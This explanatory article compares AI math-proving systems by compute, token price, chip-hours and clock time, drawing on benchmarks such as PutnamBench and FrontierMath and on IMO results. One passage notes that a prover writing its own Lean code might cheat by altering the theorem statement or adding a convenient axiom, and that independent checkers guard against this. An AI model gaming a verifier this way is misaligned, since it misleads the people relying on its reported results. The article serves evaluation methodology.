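# Comparing AI results on hard mathematics at equal compute and cost

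## How AI systems work on hard mathematics and what a score leaves out

AI systems now solve mathematics problems that range from student competitions to questions that had been open for decades. Their developers usually report a score, which is the percentage of a fixed set of problems that the system solved. The score depends on the language model inside the system, the method built around it, and the amount of computation spent on each problem, but it doesn't show what that amount was. When systems are compared at equal compute and cost, a difference in scores can be evidence about the methods.

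PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from a North American university competition. Goedel-Architect, a system from a group based mostly at Princeton University, solved 75.6% of them, and a system called Humanfia solved all of them. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists the reported cost per problem as $0.44 for Goedel-Architect and $44.50 for Humanfia, about a hundred times as much. It is hard to tell from these results whether Humanfia has the better method, because they do not show how many problems each system would solve with the other's budget.

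Higher costs also don't always come with higher scores. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of an earlier system, Hilbert, at roughly $244 per problem, and Hilbert solved 70.0%. Ganguly and colleagues proved 670 of the 672 problems with their own system, EUREKA, for $0.17 each at list prices. These systems differ in their language models, the software around the model, and how their costs are counted, so a table of scores and prices can't show which of these differences explains the results.

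### The model and the harness

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text. It writes one token at a time, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and every token takes computation. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a problem, and training compute is the computation used to train it. The two can differ enormously. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training phase of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for AI, and a TPU-day is one such chip running for a day). AlphaProof needed that training only once, and can then run on a new problem for as little as two minutes on one chip.

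Current models write out long reasoning before they answer. They try one approach and switch to another when a step fails, and all of this text costs money. A model produces only text, so developers run it inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, feedback and a working loop. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used a deliberately simple harness. It sends the problem to the model, runs whatever command the model writes, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back for the next turn. The model has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports how much time and money remain. Through the command line, it can use Python, a computer algebra system and the proof checker Lean. The loop continues until the model solves the problem or reaches its budget, a spending limit set in advance. In the main experiment, the budget was $50 per problem. An attempt is one such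 run, from a fresh start to a final answer or the end of the budget.

Those loops can be long. In EUREKA's recorded runs, each solved problem took an average of about 55 model calls and 61 tool calls.

### Two ways of checking the work

The older way to grade a mathematics problem automatically is to compare the final answer with a known one. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, uses this method. It has 338 original problems by expert mathematicians, including 43 exceptionally hard ones that form a separate "Tier 4". A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, the model may reason and run Python code, and must then submit a short function that returns the answer, often a whole number. The model has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what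 it writes, and the test software forces it to answer at 660,000.

A correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound, and the grading is only as good as the problems and their answer key. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of them and removing 12. (OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.)

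The other way is to require a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step. *PutnamBench* (2024) includes a problem from the 1988 competition that asks for a proof that, for all integers a and b of at least 2, there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. The prover receives this as a Lean statement followed by the word "sorry", which marks a missing proof. It must replace "sorry" with a series of tactics, which are small commands that each simplify or prove part of what remains. For this problem, it can supply x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 and have Lean confirm the algebra. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message that the model can use on its next turn. Finally, a small core program called the kernel verifies the complete proof.

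What the kernel verifies is that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field, stress that this leaves open whether the formal statement captures the problem that somebody meant to ask. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran into exactly this. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled a question about the "density" of a set of integers under one reading of the word, and the intended reading turned out to be another. (After the correction the system settled that version too.)

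A system that writes its own Lean code might also cheat, for instance by altering the statement or adding a convenient axiom. Separate checking programs guard against this, and their results agree closely. Out of 492 conjectures, Adamczewski counted 147 as solved by one model using one checker and 144 using another.

Three collections of Lean problems matter most for comparing budgets. PutnamBench takes its problems from the William Lowell Putnam Competition for undergraduates. The benchmark began with 640 problems and now has 672 in Lean, all with known solutions.

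The second collection is those 492 conjectures, which come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences and their properties. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model select them and translate them into Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of them. Adamczewski later turned the set into a benchmark, OEIS Open, and the best model resolved 30% of it with $50 per attempt. The conjectures were open problems, though mathematicians had probably given most of them little attention.

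The open problems of Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed hundreds of them, are a harder test, and two selections from them are in use. AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 statements that volunteers had put into Lean by then and resolved nine. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures chosen for their difficulty and interest. With $300 per conjecture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two and four other models resolved none. This benchmark accepts only Lean proofs and, despite its name, is separate from FrontierMath.

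### Where extra computation enters

The simplest way to use more compute on a problem is to let the model write more before it answers, and many models now have a setting for this. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on the Chinese model that EUREKA uses, describes a reasoning-effort control that lets users trade off cost and accuracy. A published score may come from any effort setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 97.6% for the model on FrontierMath's Tier 4, against 83.0% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that scores are "the maximum at any effort". This is a fair way to present the best a model can do, but it doesn't show how many tokens each model needed to reach its score.

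A system can also attempt a problem more than once. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so a second attempt may take a different approach. In an older result from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* comparison, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Together the runs solved eight, so the score was 13% counting one attempt and 17% counting both. Researchers write the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds as pass@k. Chance can matter a good deal on open problems. In a series of extra attempts with varying budgets and settings, Adamczewski and Bloom found that GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a well-known statement about trees inside graphs, in one attempt out of three.

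Starting again throws away whatever the failed attempt got right. In Lean, a file with "sorry" gaps still compiles, so a system can keep the finished parts of a proof and work on the gaps. AlphaProof searches a tree in which each branch is a different next tactic, guided by a neural network that estimates which branches are promising. When Hubert and colleagues raised its search budget from two minutes to twelve hours on one TPU, a factor of 360, the share of problems solved rose by more than ten percentage points on two sets of competition problems. AlphaProof Nexus, in its most elaborate form, keeps a population of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks them by how promising they look, and the system works further on the better ones.

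Goedel-Architect first writes a blueprint, a plan of smaller statements that together imply the theorem, and tries to prove each one. It then rewrites the plan around the ones that failed. The first blueprint was enough to solve 200 PutnamBench problems (29.8%), and up to 16 rounds of rewriting raised the total to 508, the 75.6% given at the start. Chung and colleagues report this as pass@1 because each problem gets only one initial blueprint. The label is defensible, but "one attempt" can mean very different amounts of work. It can cover 16 revisions of the plan here, with many calls to Lean in each, whereas an older kind of prover writes a whole proof in a single pass and never sees an error message.

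In all of these cases the model stays the same. The option that uses the most compute is to keep training it during the test. When ordinary search fails on a problem, AlphaProof can generate many variants of it, some simpler and some more general, and learn from its attempts to prove them. By the time it returns to the original problem, its network has adapted to that problem. This solved a further 15 percentage points of the problems in both sets, beyond the twelve-hour search, but took hundreds of TPU-days per problem instead of half a TPU-day. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model, for problems where a solution can be better or worse rather than simply right or wrong, and each problem costs a few hundred dollars. This blurs the line between training and inference, but when comparing budgets it makes sense to count such training as inference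 compute, since the system does it for the problem at hand.

### Why mathematics rewards extra search

Lean checks proofs automatically, so if one candidate in a thousand is correct, the checker finds it and nobody has to read the other 999. In most fields, a person would have to find the good answer. Checking a proof also takes much less time than writing one. In EUREKA's single-agent runs on problems it solved, calls to the model took 86% of the time and calls to Lean about 9%. Extra search therefore turns into solved problems with very little loss, and Adamczewski found that the share of OEIS conjectures solved was still rising at $200 per problem, the largest budget in the experiment.

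With Lean, the checker is available during the work, so a system can use every success it produces. Final answers do not quite allow this. When GPT-5 Pro gives different answers in two runs, only someone with the answer key knows which to keep. A grader can therefore compute that the two runs together solved 17% of the problems, but a user with an unsolved problem could not rely on that rate.

First Proof, a series of tests on unpublished research problems, needed thirty experts to review the proofs, written in ordinary prose, that were submitted in its third batch. Jiang and colleagues write that an incorrect solution in that batch could receive a negative score, while a blank page received zero for correctness, in order to penalize systems that wasted the referees' time.

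Mathematics suits AI because answers are easy to check, but this also makes scores hard to interpret, since a developer with a larger budget can often raise a score without any new idea. The problem is worse with individual announcements of solved open problems, which, as Terence Tao has complained, often leave out the failures and the cost. To compare two systems, one must first decide whether to count tokens, chip-hours, money or elapsed time, and then find out how each system's success depends on that quantity over a range of budgets. Even then, one still has to determine whether the higher score came from a better algorithm, a better model or a larger budget.

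## Tokens, chip-hours and money as measures of effort

Researchers use five main units to measure the effort behind a result, and two systems that match in one unit can differ widely in another. The most basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The other four are often easier to observe, but they depend on more than the calculation.

| Unit | What it counts | What can differ between two equal totals |
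|---|---|---|
| Operation | Additions and multiplications | The chips, the time they take and their price |
| Token | Pieces of text that the model reads or writes | The size of the model, and so the operations per token |
| Chip-hour | One chip in use for one hour | The speed of the chip and how much of that speed the work uses |
| Energy | Electricity, in kilowatt-hours | The efficiency of the chips and their cooling |
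| Money | Dollars paid, or dollars a price list would charge | Prices, discounts and profit margins |

### Operations per token

A language model stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. For each token of input or output, it multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a sum, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. Training takes about 6N operations per token because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter.

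The arithmetic needed per token is proportional to a model's parameter count, so a token from a model with 70 billion parameters takes ten times as much as a token from one with 7 billion. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses this rule to equalize compute between models of different sizes. Given C operations, a model with N parameters gets C/(2N) samples, so the smaller model gets ten samples for each one from the larger.

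A model's advertised size can also be a poor guide to how much computation it needs, because many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The theorem prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so it needs about 74 billion operations per token. Goedel-Prover-V2 has only 32 billion parameters but uses all of them, so it needs nearly as many operations, 64 billion per token.

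*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 open models by the number of operations they performed. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models with more than 30 billion by writing much longer reasoning, and still used less computation. A comparison by tokens would have made the small models look less efficient than the large ones.

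The 2N rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. According to formulas from Prucs and colleagues, each layer in a standard design performs about 24d² operations per token with its parameters and another 4ds for attention, where d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and s is the number of earlier tokens. The two are equal when s = 6d. For a model of width 5,000, that happens at 30,000 tokens, and an attempt at a hard problem can easily run longer. Many newer designs need less computation for attention, so the point where the two are equal varies from model to model.

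Anyone who has a model's parameters can count operations directly. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026), a study of puzzle-solving models, did this with a profiler, a tool that records the operations a program performs. The study counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and averaged over all puzzles, including the failures. Outsiders can't do this for closed models, whose providers rarely disclose enough information. For this reason, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared monetary cost in *h1*, a study of a simple harness for Lean, though they would have preferred to compare operations.

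### From tokens to chip-hours to dollars

One chip can do as much computation in an hour as another does in many hours. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) converts chip time into operations by assuming 125 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's V100, 312 trillion for the A100 and 1,671 trillion for the H100. By these figures, an H100-hour equals about 13 V100-hours. But these are peak rates, and chips reach only part of them in actual use.

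*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) converts tokens to computing time and then to cost for two provers on PutnamBench. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 makes 1,024 attempts per problem and writes an average of 6,752 tokens in each, for a total of 6.91 million tokens. The model needs a machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, the type of chip that most AI models run on. If that machine produces 2,500 tokens per second, the work takes 0.77 hours, or 6.1 GPU-hours across the eight GPUs. At $3.00 per GPU-hour, one problem costs about $18.30.

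For Seed-Prover 1.5, the calculation starts from a reported budget of 10 GPU-days per problem on the H20, a slower Nvidia chip. That is 240 GPU-hours, and at $0.70 per hour it costs about $169 (the exact product is $168). Both results depend heavily on the hourly rate:

| Prover | GPU-hours per problem | At $0.70 per hour | At $1.50 per hour | At $3.00 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 6.1 | $4.27 | $9.15 | $18.30 |
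| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 240 | $168 | $360 | $720 |

Seed-Prover 1.5 uses 39 times as many GPU-hours per problem as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and costs nine times as much at the published rates. Using a lower rate for the slower chip is reasonable, but it means the cost ratio partly reflects rental prices.

The cost depends just as much on the assumed speed. By the 2N rule, 6.91 million tokens take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Over 6.1 GPU-hours, that is 23 trillion operations per second on each chip, at most a few percent of what an H200 can do. Such low rates are normal when a model generates text, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. Still, a better-tuned server that produced 10,000 tokens per second would bring the cost below $5 with no change to the prover.

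Estimates of Hilbert's cost differ even more. Chung and colleagues put it at $244 per problem. Hilbert uses an average of 24.4 million tokens per solved problem. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues attribute 64% of them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, price those at $2.50 per million and arrive at $39. This leaves out the other 8.8 million tokens, which a second model generates on local chips. According to Moalla and colleagues, the $244 is an estimate for a run with a single attempt per problem. Hilbert's developers tracked the compute of such a run, which solved 55.9% of the problems, but not that of the longer campaign that solved 70.0%. Neither price therefore applies to the 70.0% score, which usually appears beside them.

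### Token prices and caching

Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token, at different rates for reading and writing. Since a harness sends the whole conversation back at every turn, the model soon rereads far more text than it writes. To avoid repeating the work, the provider can cache the intermediate results of earlier reading, and it charges much less for tokens it has already processed this way ("cached" tokens).

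Moalla and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens of uncached input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. They list DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14, $0.0028 and $0.28, so its output tokens cost 100 times as much as its cached input tokens.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens in each of 50 turns and rereads everything it has written before each new turn. It writes 100,000 tokens in total and rereads 2.45 million. At GPT-5.5's prices, the writing costs $3.00. The rereading adds $1.23 if all of it comes from the cache and $12.25 if none of it does, even though the number of tokens is the same.

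Real harnesses differ widely in how much of their input comes from the cache and how much of their cost comes from output. AxProverBase, a simple loop around a model, restarts its context so often that it took at most 0.5% of its input from the cache, while the h1 harness took 74% to 94%. Output accounted for 89% of AxProverBase's cost of $17.39 per problem and 34% of h1's $9.00.

A plain count of tokens can therefore be almost meaningless for a long run. Theo, the system in *Beyond the Library*, turned the main theorems of seven research papers into Lean proofs. It wrote 49.7 million tokens, read 11.0 million uncached ones and reread 14.7 billion from the cache, so more than 99% of the total was rereading. Duplicate log records can also inflate cost estimates. For one of the papers, the logs held 8,514 records of only 3,804 distinct messages. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues removed the duplicates,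 which lowered the calculated list-price cost from $1,141 to $438.

### When to use money and when to use operations

A list price includes a profit margin that outsiders don't know, and a provider can cut the price without changing the computation the model does. Prices have changed so fast from year to year that a dollar figure needs a date. Moalla and colleagues used prices from April 26, 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, from July 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from September 24 for most other models. For one open model, Leanstral 1.5, they used a different model's price. Their dollar amounts are what the recorded tokens would cost at these list prices, and they state that this is not what they spent.

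Users can pay much less than list price. Theo proved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench using about $150 worth of a $200 subscription, or a little under $5 per problem. At list prices, the same tokens would have cost $939, or about $29 per problem. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare the $5 figure with $54 for Aleph Prover, a rival system, and present Theo as far cheaper. At list prices for Theo, the gap shrinks from a factor of about eleven to a factor of about two.

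For practical choices, such as those of a mathematician with a subscription and a problem to solve, a dollar cost such as $5 is the right measure of effort. It covers everything the user has to give up and can be compared with other uses of the money. Claims about algorithms should be based on the number of operations instead, because a provider can make a method cheaper by lowering its prices, even if nobody has found a better way to prove theorems.

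When operation counts are unavailable, a good compromise is to run both methods on the same model and price their tokens from the same list, as Moalla and colleagues did where they could. The provider's margin then affects both methods about equally. Dollars still don't track operations exactly. By the 2N rule, reading and writing a token take about the same arithmetic, yet GPT-5.5's output tokens cost six times as much as its uncached input tokens. A model can read many tokens at once but usually writes them one at a time, which occupies the chip for longer, so dollars in such a comparison probably track chip time more closely than operations.

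### What to include in the bill

Each unit also needs a definition of what it counts, because an attempt uses more than the model's computation. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) counts only what the model generates, and assumes that the effort of checking candidates is negligible or equal for all methods. That assumption is often accurate enough for Lean proofs of competition problems, judging by EUREKA's short checking times.

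Counting only the cost of the model is less safe when the candidates are themselves programs that take a lot of compute to run. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, the model writes programs that search for better mathematical constructions, and each can run for up to ten minutes. With 25,600 programs per problem, the total running time could reach about 4,270 hours, in addition to the roughly $500 for the model.

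Development runs are easy to leave out of a compute total. Kripner and Straka trained a small prover from scratch and reported a total of 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations for one final run and its evaluation. This excludes several earlier experiments that they used to choose the settings by hand. Leaving those out makes sense when estimating the compute needed to repeat the result, but an estimate of the compute used to find the method would have to include them.

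There is no agreed way to convert human help into tokens, chip-hours or money. The developers of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, say they suggested ideas such as Newton-type methods (a family of numerical techniques). *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports that its team never intervened. An expert's hint might save thousands of dollars of search or nothing, and the time the expert spent would not show which. It seems better to describe the help separately than to invent a price for it.

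Training makes the largest difference to these comparisons. Kripner and Straka calculate that AlphaProof used 17,000 times as many operations as their prover if they count only AlphaProof's main training phase, and 63,000 times as many if they add the translation of its training problems into Lean and its learning during the test. Their total for their own prover omits the computation another group used to produce the Lean problems it was trained on.

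Similar omissions affect provers built on existing models. BFS-Prover's reported budget excludes the training of the model it started from, which had 7 billion parameters and had learned from about 18 trillion tokens. At 6N operations per token, that training took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, or 2,000 times Kripner and Straka's entire budget. BFS-Prover scored 73% on MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, compared with Kripner and Straka's 51%.

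### Learning during the test

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) applies the two rules above to learning during the test, counting 2N operations for each token that the model processes and 6N for each token that it trains on. Learning from a token therefore takes three times as many operations as producing it, and a system that does both performs 8N operations per token.

The main comparison in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* matches the number of samples but not the number of operations. For each problem, the system takes 50 training steps. In each step it generates 512 candidate solutions, scores them and adjusts the model to favor the best. The baseline draws the same total number of candidates, 25,600, from the same model without any learning, and keeps the best one. By the rule, the learning system uses about four times as much computation. The true factor is probably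 somewhat lower, because the system adjusts only a small set of added parameters and can skip part of the calculation.

On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which asks for the value of a constant in number theory, the learning system proved an upper bound of 0.380876 (lower is better), beating AlphaEvolve's record of 0.380924. Plain sampling reached 0.380906, so more than a third of the improvement required no learning. On a second problem, about how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, the learning system set another record of 1.50287, while plain sampling reached 1.51004, worse than the best bound by humans. Four times as many samples might have narrowed the gap on the first problem but seem unlikely to have closed it on the second, so the case that learning helped is much stronger for the second.

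*Aristotle* (2025), which describes a prover for olympiad problems, reports a similar comparison. When it learned during the test, the system solved difficult problems that its base model had missed "at the same search budget". A budget for search alone would not cover the computation used for retraining. A fair test would give the base model extra attempts that use the same amount of computation as the retraining.

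### Spreading training over many problems

Other training serves every later problem. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes it as a fixed cost: once the parameters exist, any number of copies can use them, while inference costs something each time. If F is the one-time cost of training and development, n is the number of problems that share it, and c is what each problem costs by itself, then

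total cost per problem = F/n + c.

Here c includes inference, learning during the test, checking and any human help. All the terms have to be in the same unit, usually money.

Suppose system A uses an existing model and costs $30 per problem. System B solves the same problems but needs $100,000 of special training, after which each problem costs $5. B saves $25 per problem, so it breaks even after 100,000/25 = 4,000 problems. Over the 672 problems of PutnamBench, B would cost about $154 per problem including training, about five times as much as A. Over 100,000 problems, it would cost $6 per problem. A table that lists only c, the cost per problem excluding training, would show B costing one-sixth as much as A in both cases.

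*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives the same kind of break-even point in operations for two equally good models, the smaller of which trained for longer. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²³ more operations to train than one with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion. The smaller model then saves 80 billion operations on each token it generates, so it breaks even after 12 trillion tokens. That is about 1.7 million problems at DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 6.91 million tokens per problem.

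No mathematics benchmark is that large, but a general-purpose model has many other uses. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reports that the leading commercial systems apparently use more computation in deployment than in training. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) cites an estimate that inference takes 80% to 90% of all AI computing power. When the training cost is spread over all this use, each mathematics problem accounts for only a tiny share. If two harnesses use the same general model, the share per token is the same for both, so the comparison can reasonably leave it out.

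A specialized prover's training compute is spread over fewer problems, because it may never be used on more than a few thousand. Kripner and Straka count about 180,000 TPU-days for AlphaProof before the test began. That is about 738 TPU-days for each of the 244 problems in the MiniF2F test set, more than the 500 per problem that they count for learning during the test.

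## Clock time and running searches in parallel

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, so the total doesn't show which of the two was large. A thousand chips running for one hour and one chip running for a thousand hours, or about six weeks, both come to 1,000 chip-hours. If the chips are identical and equally busy, the two runs perform the same number of operations, and at a fixed hourly rate per chip they cost the same. Whether they also solve the same problems depends on how well the work can be divided among chips.

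### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Independent attempts divide perfectly. Suppose a prover makes 1,000 attempts at a theorem, each an hour long on one chip. No attempt needs anything from the others, so a thousand chips do in an hour what one chip does in six weeks. (The single chip does have one advantage, since it can stop at the first success. The thousand chips have all spent their hour by then.)

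A single line of reasoning can hardly be split across chips, because a model chooses each token based on the earlier ones and can't build on a lemma it hasn't found yet. Several chips can share the arithmetic for one token, which helps somewhat, but a thousand chips don't make the reasoning a thousand times faster.

Most systems mix the two kinds of work, and a rule known as Amdahl's law gives the best possible speed-up. If a job takes T hours on one chip, and a fraction s of it has to happen in sequence, then on P chips it takes at least

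sT + (1 − s)T/P hours.

With T = 1,000 and s = 10%, a thousand chips need about 101 hours, and adding more chips cannot bring the time below 100 hours. Most of the chips would also be idle most of the time.

The system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* is an example of such a mixture. The 512 programs in each of its 50 training steps can run side by side, but the next step has to wait for their results. If every program took the full ten minutes allowed, 512 machines could complete the 4,270 hours of running time in 8 hours and 20 minutes, and adding more machines would not shorten that. Goedel-Architect can likewise work on the separate statements in a blueprint at the same time, but how it rewrites the blueprint each round depends on what failed in the round before.

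A time limit caps the length of any one line of reasoning, but not the number that can run at once. At 100 tokens per second, a model can write 1.62 million tokens in four and a half hours, and a thousand copies can write 1.62 billion. Many short attempts aren't equivalent to a few long ones that use the same total number of tokens, but a developer with enough chips can run many long ones.

### AlphaProof's three days

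The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the main contest for pre-university students. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, three in each of two 4.5-hour sessions. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the 2024 problems.

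People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof took up to three days to solve two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Together, the two systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

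AlphaProof also relied on learning during the test, training on variations of the contest problems until it found a full solution. If this took about 500 TPU-days per problem, as on the benchmarks in the *Nature* paper by Hubert and colleagues, then finishing in three days required roughly 170 chips per problem. Finishing within one 4.5-hour session would have required about 2,700. Google could probably have spread the attempts at the variations over that many chips, but the rounds of learning have to happen one after another, so AlphaProof might not have met the deadline however many chips it had. The three days depended on how many chips Google assigned as well as on the algorithm.

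On the day of the announcement, mathematicians raised concerns about both time and computing power in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a discussion that Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team opened. Kevin Buzzard asked whether three days on a problem can earn a silver medal, and added that the students would also have solved far more with three days. Luigi Massacci pointed out that Google can compute more in a given number of hours than a mathematician can on a laptop. A larger cluster would have shortened the time Buzzard objected to, but widened the gap in computing power that Massacci described.

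### Inside the contest clock

A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's Gemini had solved five of the six 2025 problems within the 4.5-hour limit, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate anything into Lean. It also used "parallel thinking", exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before answering. Luong and Lockhart don't say how many solutions it explored at once or how many chips it used.

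OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, collected the developers' statements in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet, and credited the result partly to scaling up test-time compute. His colleague Noam Brown added that the model thinks for hours, while OpenAI's earlier o1 thought for seconds. A summary of a podcast with the team, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, also describes this increase as the breakthrough. These statements roughly indicate how long the model reasoned but not how many copies ran, and Wei declined to go into much detail about the setup.

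Going from three days to 4.5 hours cuts the clock time by a factor of 16. The amount of computation may have fallen by more than that, or not at all, since using 16 times as many chips would produce the same speedup. The move from formal to ordinary language was progress in what the systems could do, but it doesn't show that they became more efficient.

Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the system or the process behind them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that, according to the IMO president, the organizers cannot validate the amount of compute used. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer who helped set and grade the problems calls claims of "officially graded" AI solutions misrepresentations at best, because consulting a few individual graders is different from grading through the contest's official channels. The volunteer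 wants an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the test conditions.

Some of that had happened by July 2026. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at that month's Olympiad, a result only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited any human intervention during testing and the organizers graded the solutions. These conditions controlled time and human help much better than in 2024, but the article doesn't mention a limit on computation or say how much was used.

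### Terence Tao on what a medal means

In July 2025 posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, Tao, a Fields medalist who won an IMO gold medal as a boy, argued that an AI system's capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance it gets and with how its developers report the results. People tend to treat a task as either within reach of current AI or out of reach.

To illustrate, Tao imagined changes to the students' exam. They might have several days for each problem, or sit inside an expensive "time acceleration machine" in which months pass during the 4.5 hours. Their team leader might rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, let them use computer algebra and proof assistants, or steer them away from dead ends. All six might work on the same problem and share partial results. The leader might submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw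 the team if none was good enough. Although the students would still have written every solution, a team that couldn't reliably win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these.

Several of the changes match what developers did. AlphaProof had days instead of hours, a translated exam and a proof assistant. Gemini combined parallel lines of work, much as the six students would. Its instructions also included general tips on approaching Olympiad problems, which are a weaker form of help than hints about a particular problem. The time acceleration machine is the closest match to a large cluster, because in both cases the work still takes 4.5 hours by an outside clock.

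The rules for selecting solutions can matter as much as the time. The article in Scientific American notes that models often generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. Selection is part of the method when the model does it by itself, and the reported cost should include it, but selection by people after the fact is not part of the method. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, from a company that makes a coding harness, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 problems, one above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. That score takes the best of several attempts at each problem, but the 12 cents leaves out the cost of the other attempts.

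Tao concluded that simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, are unreliable without a controlled test that the competing teams did not choose themselves. He declined to comment on any self-reported competition result whose methodology was not public in advance.

### Is a time limit fair to a machine?

A time limit works well as a limit on effort for students. Each contestant has only one brain, so 4.5 hours is roughly the same allowance for everyone. An AI developer, however, can choose how many copies of a system to run in parallel, and the time it takes to finish depends on that choice.

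Mowshowitz used this difference to defend the 2025 results. He argued that AI systems can run many processes on many computers in the real world, so doing so is as fair for them as using many neurons at once is for a person. He also doubted that Tao's changes would help most people. He expected that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with extra days and teammates, as long as they had no proof assistant, internet search or strong hints.

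This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI systems won medals only because of the format. It doesn't help much with comparing methods, and Mowshowitz doesn't claim that it does. He calls Tao's objections valid, says they matter mainly for comparing models, and accepts that someone might reasonably want a category with limited compute.

If clock time is arbitrary for a machine, a fair limit has to be defined another way. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring an AI system's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. Larger tasks also take people more work, so a higher AI cost is unremarkable if the human cost rises in proportion. By this standard, a result relies on extra inference compute only when the fraction rises. The essay suggests that some of the key advances behind the 2025 gold medals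 came from developers learning to use much more compute relative to human cost. It gives no figures for the Olympiad, and the companies published none that would test this.

The comparison is easier with 2026 prices. If a contestant's time is worth $50 an hour, a human attempt at the whole nine-hour exam costs $450. Cline's figures put DeepSeek V4 Flash at 12 cents and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 140 times that, or $17. Both models would still cost less than the contestant if a dozen runs were discarded for each one reported. Whatever the 2025 systems cost, a gold-level score in 2026 did not require spending more than a human attempt would.

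### A contest that fixes the hardware

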